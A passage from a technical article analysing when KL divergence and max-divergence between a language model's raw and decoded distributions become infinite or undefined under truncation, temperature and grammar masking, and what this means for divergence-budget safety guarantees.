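# Infinite and undefined KL divergence under truncated, temperature-scaled and constrained decoding

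## Divergence budgets and the distribution that is actually sampled

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, drawn from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries or more. At each step, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The text that reaches a user is rarely sampled from these probabilities unchanged. Decoding software removes unlikely tokens, sharpens or flattens the distribution over the rest, and sometimes forbids tokens that would break a required format such as JSON.

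Some safety and training methods limit how far one distribution of this kind may move from another, usually measuring the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence or its worst-case counterpart, the max-divergence. Deleting tokens can make both divergences infinite, depending on which of the two distributions has lost tokens.

### From scores to text

The network's raw output at each step is one real number per token, the logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

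p(v | prefix) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the prefix is the prompt plus everything generated so far. Only differences between logits matter, because adding the same constant to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). The exponential of a real number is always positive, so in theory every token has some chance of coming next, even one that would make no sense there.

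A sampler draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again, until it draws an end-of-sequence token. The probability of a whole response is the product of its per-token probabilities. The base distribution, p, therefore refers both to the next-token distribution at temperature 1 with no tokens removed and to the distribution over whole responses that it implies.

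Decoding settings replace p with something else. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes decoding in just these terms, as the choice of a new distribution q given the model's scores. The common settings are:

- Temperature divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. T below 1 sharpens the distribution and T above 1 flattens it. Software conventionally reads T = 0 as "always take the top token", which is greedy decoding.
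- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold or more.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's.
- Grammar masking deletes every token that could not continue the text towards something a formal grammar allows.

All of these except temperature delete tokens and then renormalize, dividing the surviving probabilities by their sum so that they total 1 again. Google Cloud's *content generation parameters* documentation gives a top-p example in which tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. A and B survive. Their probabilities sum to 0.5 (the kept mass), so renormalization raises them to 0.6 and 0.4. C now has probability exactly zero, which causes trouble later. Applying all the settings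 produces the decoded distribution, q, from which the user's text is sampled.

### The two divergences

The support of a distribution is the set of outputs to which it gives probability above zero. Let q be the distribution of interest and r the reference distribution, the one from which somebody measures the distance. Then

KL(q‖r) = Σ_y q(y) · ln( q(y) / r(y) )

D∞(q‖r) = the largest value of ln( q(y) / r(y) ) over all y with q(y) > 0

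where y can range over single tokens or over whole responses. KL is the average log-ratio over outputs drawn from q, and the max-divergence D∞ is the log-ratio at the worst output. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; with base-2 logarithms it is the bit, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, treat the two as members of one family, the Rényi divergences, at orders 1 and infinity. The family never decreases as the order rises, so KL is never larger than D∞. Both are zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

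Neither KL divergence nor max-divergence is symmetric. The average in KL(q‖r) and the maximum in D∞(q‖r) both run over outputs that q can produce, so an output that only r allows adds nothing, while an output that only q allows makes both divergences infinite. A vocabulary of two tokens, "yes" and "no", shows this, using numbers that van Erven and Harremoës use for a similar purpose. Suppose q gives each token probability 1/2, while r gives "yes" probability 1 and "no" probability 0. The "no" term of KL(q‖r) is ½ · ln(½ / 0), which is infinite by definition, and no finite term can cancel it. D∞(q‖r) is infinite because of the same token. In the other direction, KL(r‖q) has a single term, 1 · ln(1 / ½) = ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (exactly 1 bit), and D∞(r‖q) has the same value.

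If r gives "no" zero probability, KL(q‖r) and D∞(q‖r) are both infinite even when q gives it a probability of only one in a million. If r instead gives "no" a probability of one in a billion, both are finite. KL(q‖r) is then about 0.000006 nats, because it is an average over q's outputs and "no" is rarely one of them. D∞(q‖r) is about 6.9 nats, because it depends only on the largest ratio of q's probability to r's, which here is 1,000. As r's probability for "no" shrinks towards zero, KL(q‖r) grows without limit, but only logarithmically. For it to reach 1 nat, r's probability for "no" would need more than 400,000 zeros after the decimal point.

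### Infinite and undefined

An infinite divergence is a legitimate value. It means that q can produce something r cannot, and both distributions are valid. An undefined divergence is a separate failure with two different causes.

A truncation rule such as top-k or top-p always keeps at least one token, and *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) includes this requirement in its formal definition by excluding the empty set. A grammar mask, however, can delete the whole vocabulary at some step. Renormalization then divides zero by zero, so there is no next-token distribution to compare.

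Generation can also fail to end. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) proves that top-k and nucleus sampling can produce infinitely long sequences even from a recurrent model (an older kind of network than today's transformers) that would always stop if sampled without truncation. In its construction, the end-of-sequence token falls outside the kept set at every step, so the sampler can never choose it. The probabilities of all finite responses then add up to less than 1. A process is called "tight" if these probabilities add up to 1, and tightness can fail even without truncation. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a process that, if it has not already stopped, stops with probability 1/4 at the first step and 1/8 at the second, and the probability halves at each later step. This process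 runs forever with probability about 0.58. In practice, a length limit removes the problem, provided that a response cut off at the limit counts as complete.

The other cause is computer arithmetic. If neither q nor r can produce a token, that token contributes nothing to the divergence by convention. But a program that works with logarithms stores minus infinity for both probabilities, subtracts one from the other, and gets "not a number", which makes the whole sum "not a number" too. The true divergence may be small and finite. "Not a number" and infinity in a training run therefore indicate different problems. Infinity gives information about the supports unless it is a rounding artefact, whereas "not a number" may not.

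### Why anyone sets a budget

A divergence budget is an upper limit on the KL or max-divergence of a distribution q from a specified reference distribution r. People set one because they trust r, or have measured how often it fails, and want some of that confidence to carry over to q. Quantilizers and other proposals for limiting an optimizing system rest on this idea. The KL penalties that developers use when training models with reinforcement learning also rest on it, more loosely.

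In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) compare a model with a "safe" model that had no access to a given copyrighted work, and require the first to diverge from the second by at most k bits on every prompt. If the safe model would almost never reproduce the work by accident, the other model should not reproduce it often either.

The step from "close to r" to "rarely fails" takes two lines for the max-divergence. By definition, every output y satisfies

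q(y) ≤ exp( D∞(q‖r) ) · r(y)

Let E be any failure event, that is, any set of outputs somebody would count as failures. Adding up both sides over the outputs in E gives

P_q(E) ≤ exp( D∞(q‖r) ) · P_r(E)

The inequality holds for all events at once, so whoever sets the budget doesn't need to list E or even to have thought of it. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that exp(D∞) equals the largest ratio P_q(A)/P_r(A) that any event A attains (or approaches, when there are infinitely many outputs), so no smaller multiplier would work for all events.

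KL gives something weaker. The proof in Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, goes by way of a coin flip. Write a for P_q(E) and b for P_r(E), and throw away everything about an output except whether it is a failure. Discarding information can't increase a KL divergence (this is the data-processing inequality), so

a · ln(a/b) + (1 − a) · ln( (1 − a)/(1 − b) ) ≤ KL(q‖r)

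The left side contains a · ln a + (1 − a) · ln(1 − a), which is never below −ln 2. It also contains (1 − a) · ln(1/(1 − b)), which is never negative and can be dropped. What remains is a · ln(1/b) − ln 2 ≤ KL(q‖r), and rearranging gives

P_q(E) ≤ ( KL(q‖r) + ln 2 ) / ln( 1 / P_r(E) )

A KL budget can give a much looser bound on the failure rate than a max-divergence budget, because the KL bound depends on the reference's failure rate only through its logarithm. Suppose the reference fails once in a million responses and the budget is 5 nats (7.2 bits). A max-divergence budget of that size caps the failure rate at e⁵ ≈ 148 times one in a million, or about 0.00015. A KL budget of the same size caps it at (5 + 0.69)/13.8, or about 0.41.

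| Budget | Cap on failures, max-divergence | Cap on failures, KL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 nat (1.4 bits) | 0.0000027 | 0.12 |
| 5 nats (7.2 bits) | 0.00015 | 0.41 |
| 10 nats (14.4 bits) | 0.022 | 0.77 |
| 14 nats (20.2 bits) | none | none |

A distribution within the KL budget can reach the 0.41 bound. Suppose we multiply the probability of every failing output under r by the same factor, so that together they hold 41% of the probability, and scale down the rest to match. The resulting distribution has a KL divergence from r of 4.99 nats, within the budget. Its max-divergence is 12.9 nats, so a max-divergence budget of 5 would have excluded it. A KL budget allows a large change in the probability of a rare event as long as the log ratio, averaged over q, stays moderate. Here it allows a one-in-a-million event to become 410,000 times as likely.

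The short formula is crude for small budgets. At a KL of zero, the two distributions are identical and the failure rate is still one in a million, but the formula allows a rate of 0.05. The coin-flip inequality before simplification is much tighter, capping the failure rate at about 0.0016 for a budget of 0.01 nats. Vyas and colleagues show that if the log-ratio rarely strays far from its average under q, a KL budget yields nearly the same exponential bound as a max-divergence budget, plus a small term for the cases where it does stray. This is an extra assumption about the two models that needs to be checked.

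When the divergence is infinite, both inequalities still hold but are useless, because their upper bounds on the failure rate are infinite. The guarantee is lost, but this isn't evidence that the system is dangerous. The output that r excludes might be a harmless synonym that q produces once in a trillion responses.

### From tokens to whole responses

Failures are usually properties of whole responses, while decoding settings act on one token at a time. The chain rule connects them. The probability of a response is a product of per-token probabilities under q and under r alike, so the log-ratio of a response is the sum of its per-token log-ratios:

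ln( q(y)/r(y) ) = Σ_t ln( q(y_t | y_<t) / r(y_t | y_<t) )

where y_t is the t-th token and y_<t is everything before it. Taking the average over responses drawn from q gives the KL divergence of whole responses as a sum over steps of the expected next-token KL, with the prefixes also drawn from q. A single response can have a negative log-ratio, since r may like it better than q does. The average over all responses cannot be negative, though Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that an estimate from a limited sample can be.

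The max-divergence for the whole response is at most the sum of the worst per-step values. It may be lower, because the worst steps need not all lie on one path.

Small per-token allowances add up quickly. Spread over 500 tokens, a max-divergence budget of 5 nats leaves 0.01 nats per token, so q can't raise any token's probability by more than about 1%. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses the chain rule in the same way to design a sampler. At each step, the sampler blends the next-token distributions of a "risky" model, which may have memorized copyrighted books, and a "safe" one trained on openly licensed text, keeping the step's KL from the safe model within an allowance. The paper tests allowances from 0.1 to 20 per token, with responses of up to 200 tokens. Over 200 tokens, even the smallest allowance adds up to 20. If the units are nats, the KL inequality then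 gives no useful bound unless the safe model's failure rate is below about one in a billion. That can be acceptable for copying, because the chance of reproducing a long passage by accident ought to shrink exponentially with its length, but it would give no protection against other kinds of failure that the safe model produces one time in a million.

By the chain rule, an infinite divergence at one step also carries over to whole responses. If q can reach a prefix and then produce a token that r forbids there, the log-ratio of that response is infinite, and so are the KL and the max-divergence over whole responses, however well q and r agree at every other step. He et al. assume that their two models have the same support. This is reasonable for two raw softmax distributions over a shared vocabulary, but it can fail once someone applies top-p to the safe model.

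### Which distribution is the reference?

Both inequalities contain P_r(E), which must be the failure rate of the same r that appears in the divergence. This is easy to get wrong because tools for computing failure rates examine different distributions. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's response satisfies a given property, using the raw probabilities at temperature 1. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) computes a lower bound on the probability of harmful output, using an algorithm that takes the temperature and top-k setting as inputs and explores only the tokens that remain after truncation. With the same weights and prompt, the two methods can examine different distributions with different failure rates. Truncation may lower the failure rate by removing failing responses, or raise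 it by removing harmless alternatives.

Suppose a developer measures failures on a baseline running with its usual top-p setting, but measures divergence from that baseline's raw probabilities. The two numbers can't be used in the same inequality because they refer to different distributions. The developer could measure both on the truncated baseline, but then r contains zeros. Using the raw baseline for both avoids the zeros, but the guarantee then starts from a distribution that nobody has been sampling. This leaves open which distribution r should be when neither the system nor its baseline is ever sampled raw.

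## Top-k, top-p and min-p: finite in one direction, infinite in the other

Top-k, top-p and min-p use different criteria to choose which tokens to keep, but all three then divide each kept token's probability by the kept mass. This shared step exactly determines the divergence between the decoded distribution q and the base distribution p.

### One number per step

Let S be the kept set at some step and p(S) the kept mass. Every token v in S gets

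q(v) = p(v) / p(S)

and every other token gets zero. For each kept token, then,

ln( q(v) / p(v) ) = −ln p(S)

The right side doesn't depend on v, so the average of the log-ratio equals its maximum, and KL(q‖p) and D∞(q‖p) are both −ln p(S). In Google Cloud's example, where the kept tokens have a total probability of 0.5, both are ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

In the other direction, deleting even one token, such as C in that example, makes KL(p‖q) and D∞(p‖q) infinite, because the softmax gives every token nonzero probability.

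In *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance*, Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues (2025) prove the same identity for attention, a transformer's internal weighting of earlier tokens, where engineers also keep only the k largest softmax weights to save computation. They also show that the total variation distance between p and q equals the dropped mass, 1 − p(S). This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any one event, so it is symmetric and never exceeds 1. If the kept mass is 0.95, no event's probability changes by more than five percentage points at that step, even though KL(p‖q) is infinite.

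Renormalizing is also the cheapest way to stay inside S. For any other distribution q′ that uses only tokens in S,

KL(q′‖p) = KL(q′‖q) − ln p(S)

and the first term on the right is never negative. No sampler confined to the kept set can have a KL divergence from p below −ln p(S), or a max-divergence below it, since the max-divergence is never smaller than the KL.

The truncated distribution's divergence from p is still −ln p(S) when S omits the most probable tokens. Locally typical sampling, for example, keeps tokens whose value of −ln p(v) is close to the average for that step, which sometimes means dropping the top token. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, found that it did so on 8.8% of nearly 2.8 million decoding steps at a strict setting.

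### How large the divergence can get

Top-p by definition keeps tokens with a total probability of at least the threshold P, so the divergence is at most ln(1/P). At P = 0.95, this is 0.051 nats per token. Truncating a single step can multiply an event's probability by at most 1/0.95, an increase of about 5%.

Top-k does not set a minimum on the retained probability directly, but the k largest of |V| probabilities must add up to at least k/|V|, where |V| is the vocabulary size. They add up to exactly that when the distribution is uniform. The KL divergence in the finite direction is therefore at most ln(|V|/k).

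For min-p, write m for the chosen fraction and p₁ for the top token's probability. Each deleted token has a probability below m · p₁, and there are at most |V| − 1 of them, so the dropped mass is less than m · (|V| − 1) · p₁. The kept mass is at least p₁. Dividing one by the other, the dropped mass is less than m · (|V| − 1) times the kept mass, and since the two add up to 1,

−ln p(S) < ln( 1 + m · (|V| − 1) )

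A distribution can come arbitrarily close to this limit if every token except the top one has a probability just below the cutoff, m · p₁, so that min-p keeps only the top token.

| Rule (vocabulary of 50,000) | Smallest possible kept mass | Worst case per token | Worst case over 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-p, P = 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.051 nats | 51 nats |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 0.001 | 6.9 nats | 6,900 nats |
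| Min-p, m = 0.05 | 0.0004 | 7.8 nats | 7,800 nats |

The figures for top-k and min-p describe almost flat distributions, which language models seldom produce. The top token's probability, p₁, gives a more informative bound, since any rule that keeps that token has a divergence of at most −ln p₁. When p₁ is 0.5, the divergence at that step is at most 0.69 nats under any of the three rules.

*The Truncation Blind Spot* reports average kept masses for five open models on human-written text: 0.96 for top-p at 0.95, 0.92 for top-k at 50 and 0.82 for top-k at 10. The average of −ln p(S) can't be below −ln of the average kept mass, so the mean divergences are at least 0.041, 0.083 and 0.20 nats per token. On ordinary text, top-k at 50 isn't much further from the base distribution than top-p at 0.95, but only top-p guarantees a useful upper limit on the divergence at every step.

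### Adding the steps together

By the chain rule, the log-ratio of a whole response is the sum of −ln p(S_t) over its steps, where S_t is the kept set at step t. None of these terms is negative, so every response the truncated sampler can produce is at least as probable under q as under p.

KL and max-divergence can differ here because the kept mass depends on the prefix, and different responses pass through different prefixes. KL(q‖p) is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over responses y drawn from q, and D∞(q‖p) is the largest value of that log-ratio among the responses q can produce. Suppose a response opens with "Yes" nine times in ten and with "Well" otherwise. Truncation removes almost nothing at the first step or after "Yes", where the model is very confident. After "Well" come 100 steps with a kept mass of 0.95 each, which give a log-ratio of −100 ln 0.95 ≈ 5.1 nats. The KL divergence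 is therefore about 0.1 × 5.1 = 0.51 nats, while the max-divergence is about 5.1 nats.

For top-p at 0.95 and 1,000 tokens, neither KL(q‖p) nor the max-divergence of q from p can exceed 51 nats (74 bits), but this limit is too loose to be useful. A max-divergence of 51 nats allows a failure to be about 10²² times as likely under q as under p, so the resulting upper bound on q's failure probability is below 1 only if the base model fails less than once in 10²² responses.

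The actual divergence is lower, because most steps keep more than the threshold, but it is still large. Khanbayov and Kurban ran a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on competition mathematics at temperature 1. At each step they recorded the kept mass under min-p at 0.05 and under top-p at 0.95, and took the absolute difference between the two logarithms. On average, the differences summed to 17.2 nats over 1,024 tokens, and to 256 nats over full responses of up to 32,768 tokens. Because no kept mass exceeds 1, these sums are also lower bounds on the divergence from p of a sampler that applies the stricter of the two rules at each step. A max-divergence of 17.2 nats allows a failure's probability to increase thirty-million-fold.

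The increase varies across responses. Truncation multiplies p(y) by 1/p(S_t) at each step, so a response with many uncertain steps gains more than one with confident steps. Khanbayov and Kurban call the product of these factors "local normalization distortion", a term from earlier work by Kempton and Burrell. Because of it, q excludes the unreachable responses and also gives the remaining ones different relative odds than the base distribution does.

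### Testing a truncated model, then sampling it raw

The infinite direction matters when, for example, a developer measures a model's failure rate with top-p at 0.95 and a customer then uses the same model without truncation. To bound the customer's failure rate using the measured one, the developer would need a finite bound on D∞(p‖q), which is infinite.

A weaker statement survives. Any response that q can produce is at least as likely under q as under p, so for a failure event E

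P_p(E) ≤ P_q(E) + P_p(the response contains a deleted token)

For a one-token answer under top-p at 0.95, the last term is at most 0.05, but it grows quickly with length. If the kept mass is 0.96 at every step, a raw response of 100 tokens avoids all the deleted tokens less than 2% of the time, so the upper bound on the raw failure rate is above 0.98. The developer's tests may still be good evidence about raw sampling, since most deleted tokens are presumably harmless, but the divergence can't be used to judge that.

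### Two nearly equal models, infinitely far apart

Truncating two distributions with the same rule doesn't guarantee a finite KL divergence between them, because the rule can set different tokens to zero in each. This can happen even with a vocabulary of three tokens, when we apply top-p at 0.95 to both a reference model and a policy (the usual name for a model in reinforcement learning).

| Token | Reference, raw | Policy, raw | Reference, truncated | Policy, truncated |
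| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.451 | 0.449 | 0.474 | 0.449 |
| C | 0.049 | 0.051 | 0 | 0.051 |

Before truncation the models are almost the same, with a KL divergence of the policy from the reference of about 0.000045 nats and a max-divergence of 0.04. But the reference's top two tokens add up to 0.951, which passes the threshold, and the policy's add up to 0.949, which doesn't, so the policy keeps C and the reference drops it. This makes both the KL divergence and the max-divergence of the truncated policy from the truncated reference infinite. The KL divergence of the truncated reference from the truncated policy is finite, but at about 0.052 nats it is still more than a thousand times the 0.000045 nats measured before truncation.

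The divergence would still be infinite if the raw models were even closer, with the probabilities of their top two tokens adding up to 0.9500001 in one and 0.9499999 in the other. Min-p at 0.1 also gives an infinite divergence on the same numbers, because its cutoff is 0.05 for both models and C is above it in one and below it in the other. Top-k with k = 2 gives a finite divergence here only because both models rank A and B highest. If they disagreed about which token ranks second, each would keep a token the other had dropped, and the divergence would be infinite in both directions.

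For whole responses, one such disagreement at any reachable prefix is enough to make the divergence infinite. A thousand-token response has so many possible prefixes that two models that differ at all will almost certainly disagree somewhere. *The Truncation Blind Spot* measures the overlap between the top-10 sets of different-sized models from the same family. The number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either averages 0.589 for GPT-2 and 0.531 for Qwen2. A value of 0.589 corresponds to about seven shared tokens out of ten. A policy early in training should overlap with its starting point far more than this, but the divergence is infinite unless, at every reachable prefix, the second distribution in the KL keeps every token that the first one keeps.

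Even two runs of the same weights on the same prompt may keep different tokens. Khanbayov and Kurban found that next-token logits moved by up to 0.94 when they changed how many prompts the hardware processed together. A rise of 0.94 in one token's logit multiplies its odds by about 2.6, which is easily enough to move it across a cutoff.

Changing the truncation rule on a single model can also make the KL divergence infinite. When one kept set contains the other, as with top-p at 0.90 and 0.95, the divergence of the narrower distribution from the wider one is finite and equals the log of the ratio of their kept masses. With different kinds of rule, the one that keeps fewer tokens can change from step to step. Khanbayov and Kurban compared min-p at 0.05 with top-p at 0.95 on grade-school mathematics problems, using the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and found that the narrower rule changed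 at least once along 99% of trajectories. After such a change, each sampler can produce sequences the other can't, so the KL divergence between them is infinite in both directions. Yet in a 256-token test their accuracy differed by only 1.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval reaching down to zero.

A KL estimate made from samples can be finite even when the true divergence is infinite. It stays finite until a sampled response contains a token to which the other distribution assigns zero probability, and if such tokens are rare, that may take millions of responses.

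### Responses that never end

The bounds so far assume a maximum length. Without one, KL(q‖p) can be infinite as well, and truncation then fails in both directions.

*Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* calls a decoding rule "incomplete" if it considers only part of the vocabulary at each step. The paper shows that if a network's internal values stay within fixed limits, as normalization layers ensure, the base probability of the end token stays above some positive number ξ at every step. The probability that raw sampling is still running after t steps is therefore at most (1 − ξ)^t, which shrinks to zero as t grows. In the paper's construction, truncation removes the end token at every step, so the truncated distribution q gives endless strings probability 1, while the base distribution p gives them probability 0.

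Deleting a token of probability ξ or more adds at least −ln(1 − ξ) nats to the KL, which is about 0.001 for ξ = 0.001. Each step adds a finite amount, but the sum is infinite because there are infinitely many steps. KL(q‖p) is infinite if q runs forever with any probability δ > 0, because the coin-flip comparison from the previous section then contains the term δ · ln(δ/0).

The paper fixes this by adding the end token to the kept set at every step. The end token is then at least as likely under q as under p, which the paper proves is enough to guarantee termination. It also makes the KL finite. If the end token has probability at least ξ at every step, the average response is at most 1/ξ tokens long, so for top-p the KL is at most ln(1/P)/ξ. With P = 0.95 and ξ = 0.001, the bound is about 51 nats. The max-divergence may still be infinite, because responses can be arbitrarily long and ln(q/p)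 may grow without bound as they get longer. Only a length limit L bounds both divergences, at L · ln(1/P).

To measure how often this happens with trained models, the paper gave small recurrent networks the first ten tokens of a Wikipedia sentence and counted continuations that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the longest training sequence. Continuations from raw sampling always ended. Greedy decoding, which is top-k with k = 1, failed to end for about 12% of prompts with one type of network and 1.5% with another. Top-p at 0.2 failed in 0.06% and 0.13% of cases, respectively. With greedy decoding, 38% of continuations from GPT-2, a 2019 transformer, reached a limit of 500 tokens.

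*A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model* (Choi, Cho and Lee, 2022) repeated the test on GPT-2 with a 1,000-token limit. With top-p, 25% of responses failed to end at a threshold of 0.2 and 14% at 0.4, while all responses ended with top-k at k = 2 or 4. These top-p thresholds are far stricter than the commonly used 0.9 or 0.95. In the earlier paper, too, failures became rarer as the kept set grew. Reaching the limit doesn't prove that a response would have gone on forever.

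Choi and colleagues propose changing the model instead of the sampler. Their version gives the end token a minimum probability of 1 − (1 − ε)^t at step t. This minimum rises towards 1, so every truncation rule must eventually keep the token. With ε = 0.00001, the model predicts text as well as ordinary GPT-2, but the minimum is only 1% after 1,000 tokens and doesn't reach 50% until about 69,000. The share of outputs that failed to end within 1,000 tokens under top-p at 0.2 therefore fell only from 25% to 21%.

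### Why truncation helps, and what it removes

People originally truncated distributions to improve the quality of generated text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced top-p sampling, argued that the low-probability tail of a language model's distribution is unreliable and that sampling from it spoils long texts.

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, offered an explanation for the bad tail, and it starts from an infinite KL divergence. Training minimizes the KL divergence of the model from real text, in the direction that becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to a word that then appears. A model that can't be sure which words are impossible therefore does best to put a little probability on all of them. Hewitt and colleagues describe the result as a mixture,

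p = λ · p* + (1 − λ) · u

where p* is the true distribution of text, u is close to uniform over the vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. Older language models, which counted short word sequences, needed this kind of smoothing explicitly. The blog version of *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* gives an example with 99% of the weight on the counts and 1% on the uniform distribution. That sounds harmless, but over 100 words the chance of drawing at least once from the uniform part is about 63%. After such a draw the model faces a word sequence it has never seen, has no counts to rely on, and produces nonsense.

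On this account, truncation is "desmoothing", an attempt to recover the support of p*. The raw model p can produce words that p* excludes, so KL(p‖p*) is infinite. If the kept set lies inside the support of p*, the truncated distribution q has a finite KL(q‖p*) at that step. But KL(p*‖q) becomes infinite if the kept set omits any word that p* allows.

Hewitt and colleagues argued that top-p removes too many legitimate words. If smoothing has a total weight of 0.2 spread over 50,000 words, it adds not much more than 0.000004 to any word's probability, so a word with a probability of 1% or more is almost certainly legitimate. But after the opening word "Donald", GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, and top-p at 0.95 deletes every other continuation. The KL divergence of q from p at that step is only 0.041 nats. Divergence in this finite direction measures how much probability the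 rule removed, so a small value doesn't show whether the removed words were good ones.

Their alternative, η-sampling, deletes a word only if its probability is below both a fixed threshold and a second threshold that falls as the model becomes more uncertain. Human raters found long GPT-2 documents generated with η-sampling more plausible than those generated with top-p. The second threshold depends on the assumption that a model's probabilities are more reliable when they are spread widely. The paper calls this assumption probably its most tenuous.

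Finlayson, Hewitt, Koller and colleagues (2023) support part of this account in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They prove that deleting tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability. They trace model errors to the softmax bottleneck. A network's final layer has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, so it can't represent every possible distribution. They use this structure to certify, without any threshold, that some tokens have nonzero true probability.

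In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested whether the problem shrinks with model size, using models from about half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. They found that as a model continues its own text, its uncertainty per token keeps rising, whereas its average loss on human text stays flat or falls slightly. On prose, this gap was barely smaller in larger models. In their simplified explanation, a model derails after generating a token that appeared only once in its training data. If the r-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/r^α, the probability of generating one of these tokens shrinks like m^(1/α − 1), where m is the amount of training data. For prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data hardly helps. At an exponent of −0.10, typical of their prose results, cutting the error tenfold takes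 ten billion times as much data. For code, α is about 1.5, and larger models did improve moderately.

Unlike desmoothing, this explanation treats a token seen once in training as real text. The model may be right to give it some probability and still handle the text that follows badly. The figures in *The Truncation Blind Spot* fit this explanation better than the view that the tail is mostly noise. Human writers chose a token outside the top 50 about 8% of the time, and top-k at 50 removes the same share of the models' probability. Tokens with probabilities below 0.0003 together hold about 4% of the models' probability and account for 4.2% of human choices. If smoothing had produced most of that tail, people would choose those tokens far less often than the models predict. *The Truncation Blind Spot* cautions that these averages don't show that the models are right in any particular context.

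Truncation also excludes content words, such as the nouns and verbs that carry a text's subject matter, more often than function words, such as "the" and "of". In the same paper's separate test on three sizes of GPT-2, top-k sampling with k = 10 excluded 42% of the word pieces in content words and 12% of those in function words. At k = 50, the rates were 24% and 3%.

The loss can accumulate when developers train a model on truncated output. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) trained GPT-2 repeatedly on its own samples. With top-p at 0.80, the model's perplexity on held-out text (the exponential of its average loss) rose from 50 to 2,189, an increase of about 3.8 nats in the loss. The loss stayed finite because softmax never gives a token zero probability. With top-p at 0.95 and 10% real text mixed into each round, perplexity reached only 82, although that version also received more training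 steps.

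## Temperature: same support, unbounded ratios

Unlike the other common decoding settings, temperature keeps every token's probability above zero, because it only divides the logits by a positive number T. At each step, the decoded distribution q and the base distribution p therefore have the same support, and the KL and max-divergence between them are finite in both directions. They can still be very large. One of the two max-divergences grows without limit as the rarest token becomes rarer, and which one depends on whether T is below or above 1.

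### The log-ratio at one step

Dividing the logits by T is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and renormalizing:

q(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Z, with Z = Σ_u p(u)^(1/T)

The log-ratio follows directly:

ln( q(v) / p(v) ) = (1 − 1/T) · ln( 1/p(v) ) − ln Z

Truncation gives every surviving token the same log-ratio. Under temperature it depends on how improbable the token was to begin with.

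When T is below 1, the factor (1 − 1/T) is negative, so the log-ratio is largest for the most probable token. Its new probability can't exceed 1, and therefore

D∞(q‖p) ≤ −ln p_max

where p_max is the top token's base probability. Greedy decoding, the limit as T goes to zero, reaches this bound if one token is strictly on top. In the other direction the rarest token sets the value, D∞(p‖q) = (1/T − 1) · ln(1/p_min) + ln Z, and this has no upper limit as p_min shrinks.

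When T is above 1, the roles swap. The rarest token gains most, and

D∞(q‖p) = (1 − 1/T) · ln( 1/p_min ) − ln Z

Here ln Z lies between zero and (1 − 1/T) · ln|V|, so it can offset only a fixed amount. At T = 2, a token with probability one in a million can become up to 1,000 times as likely, and one with probability one in a trillion up to a million times as likely. The divergence is finite in any given context, but no single bound holds for all contexts unless the differences between logits are limited. If logits never differ by more than R, neither max-divergence exceeds |1 − 1/T| · R, which is one reason to cap logits.

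For a three-token vocabulary with p = (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), squaring and renormalizing at T = 0.5 gives q ≈ (0.990, 0.0099, 0.0001). At T = 2, taking square roots and renormalizing gives q ≈ (0.703, 0.222, 0.074). A second example lowers the third token's probability to one in a million and gives the difference to the second token, so that p = (0.90, 0.099999, 0.000001).

| T | Rarest token | KL(q‖p) | D∞(q‖p) | KL(p‖q) | D∞(p‖q) |
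| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.072 | 0.095 | 0.157 | 4.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.066 | 0.093 | 0.127 | 13.6 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.176 | 2.00 | 0.120 | 0.246 |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 0.097 | 6.67 | 0.073 | 0.183 |

All values are in nats. Making the token rarer roughly triples the max-divergence in the exposed direction, while both KL divergences fall. At T = 2 the one-in-a-million token becomes 790 times as likely, yet KL(q‖p) is only 0.097 nats, so the change would barely count against a KL budget.

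The KL divergences, unlike the max-divergences, do have limits that hold in every context. For T above 1, substituting the log-ratio into the definition gives

KL(q‖p) = (T − 1) · H(q) − T · ln Z

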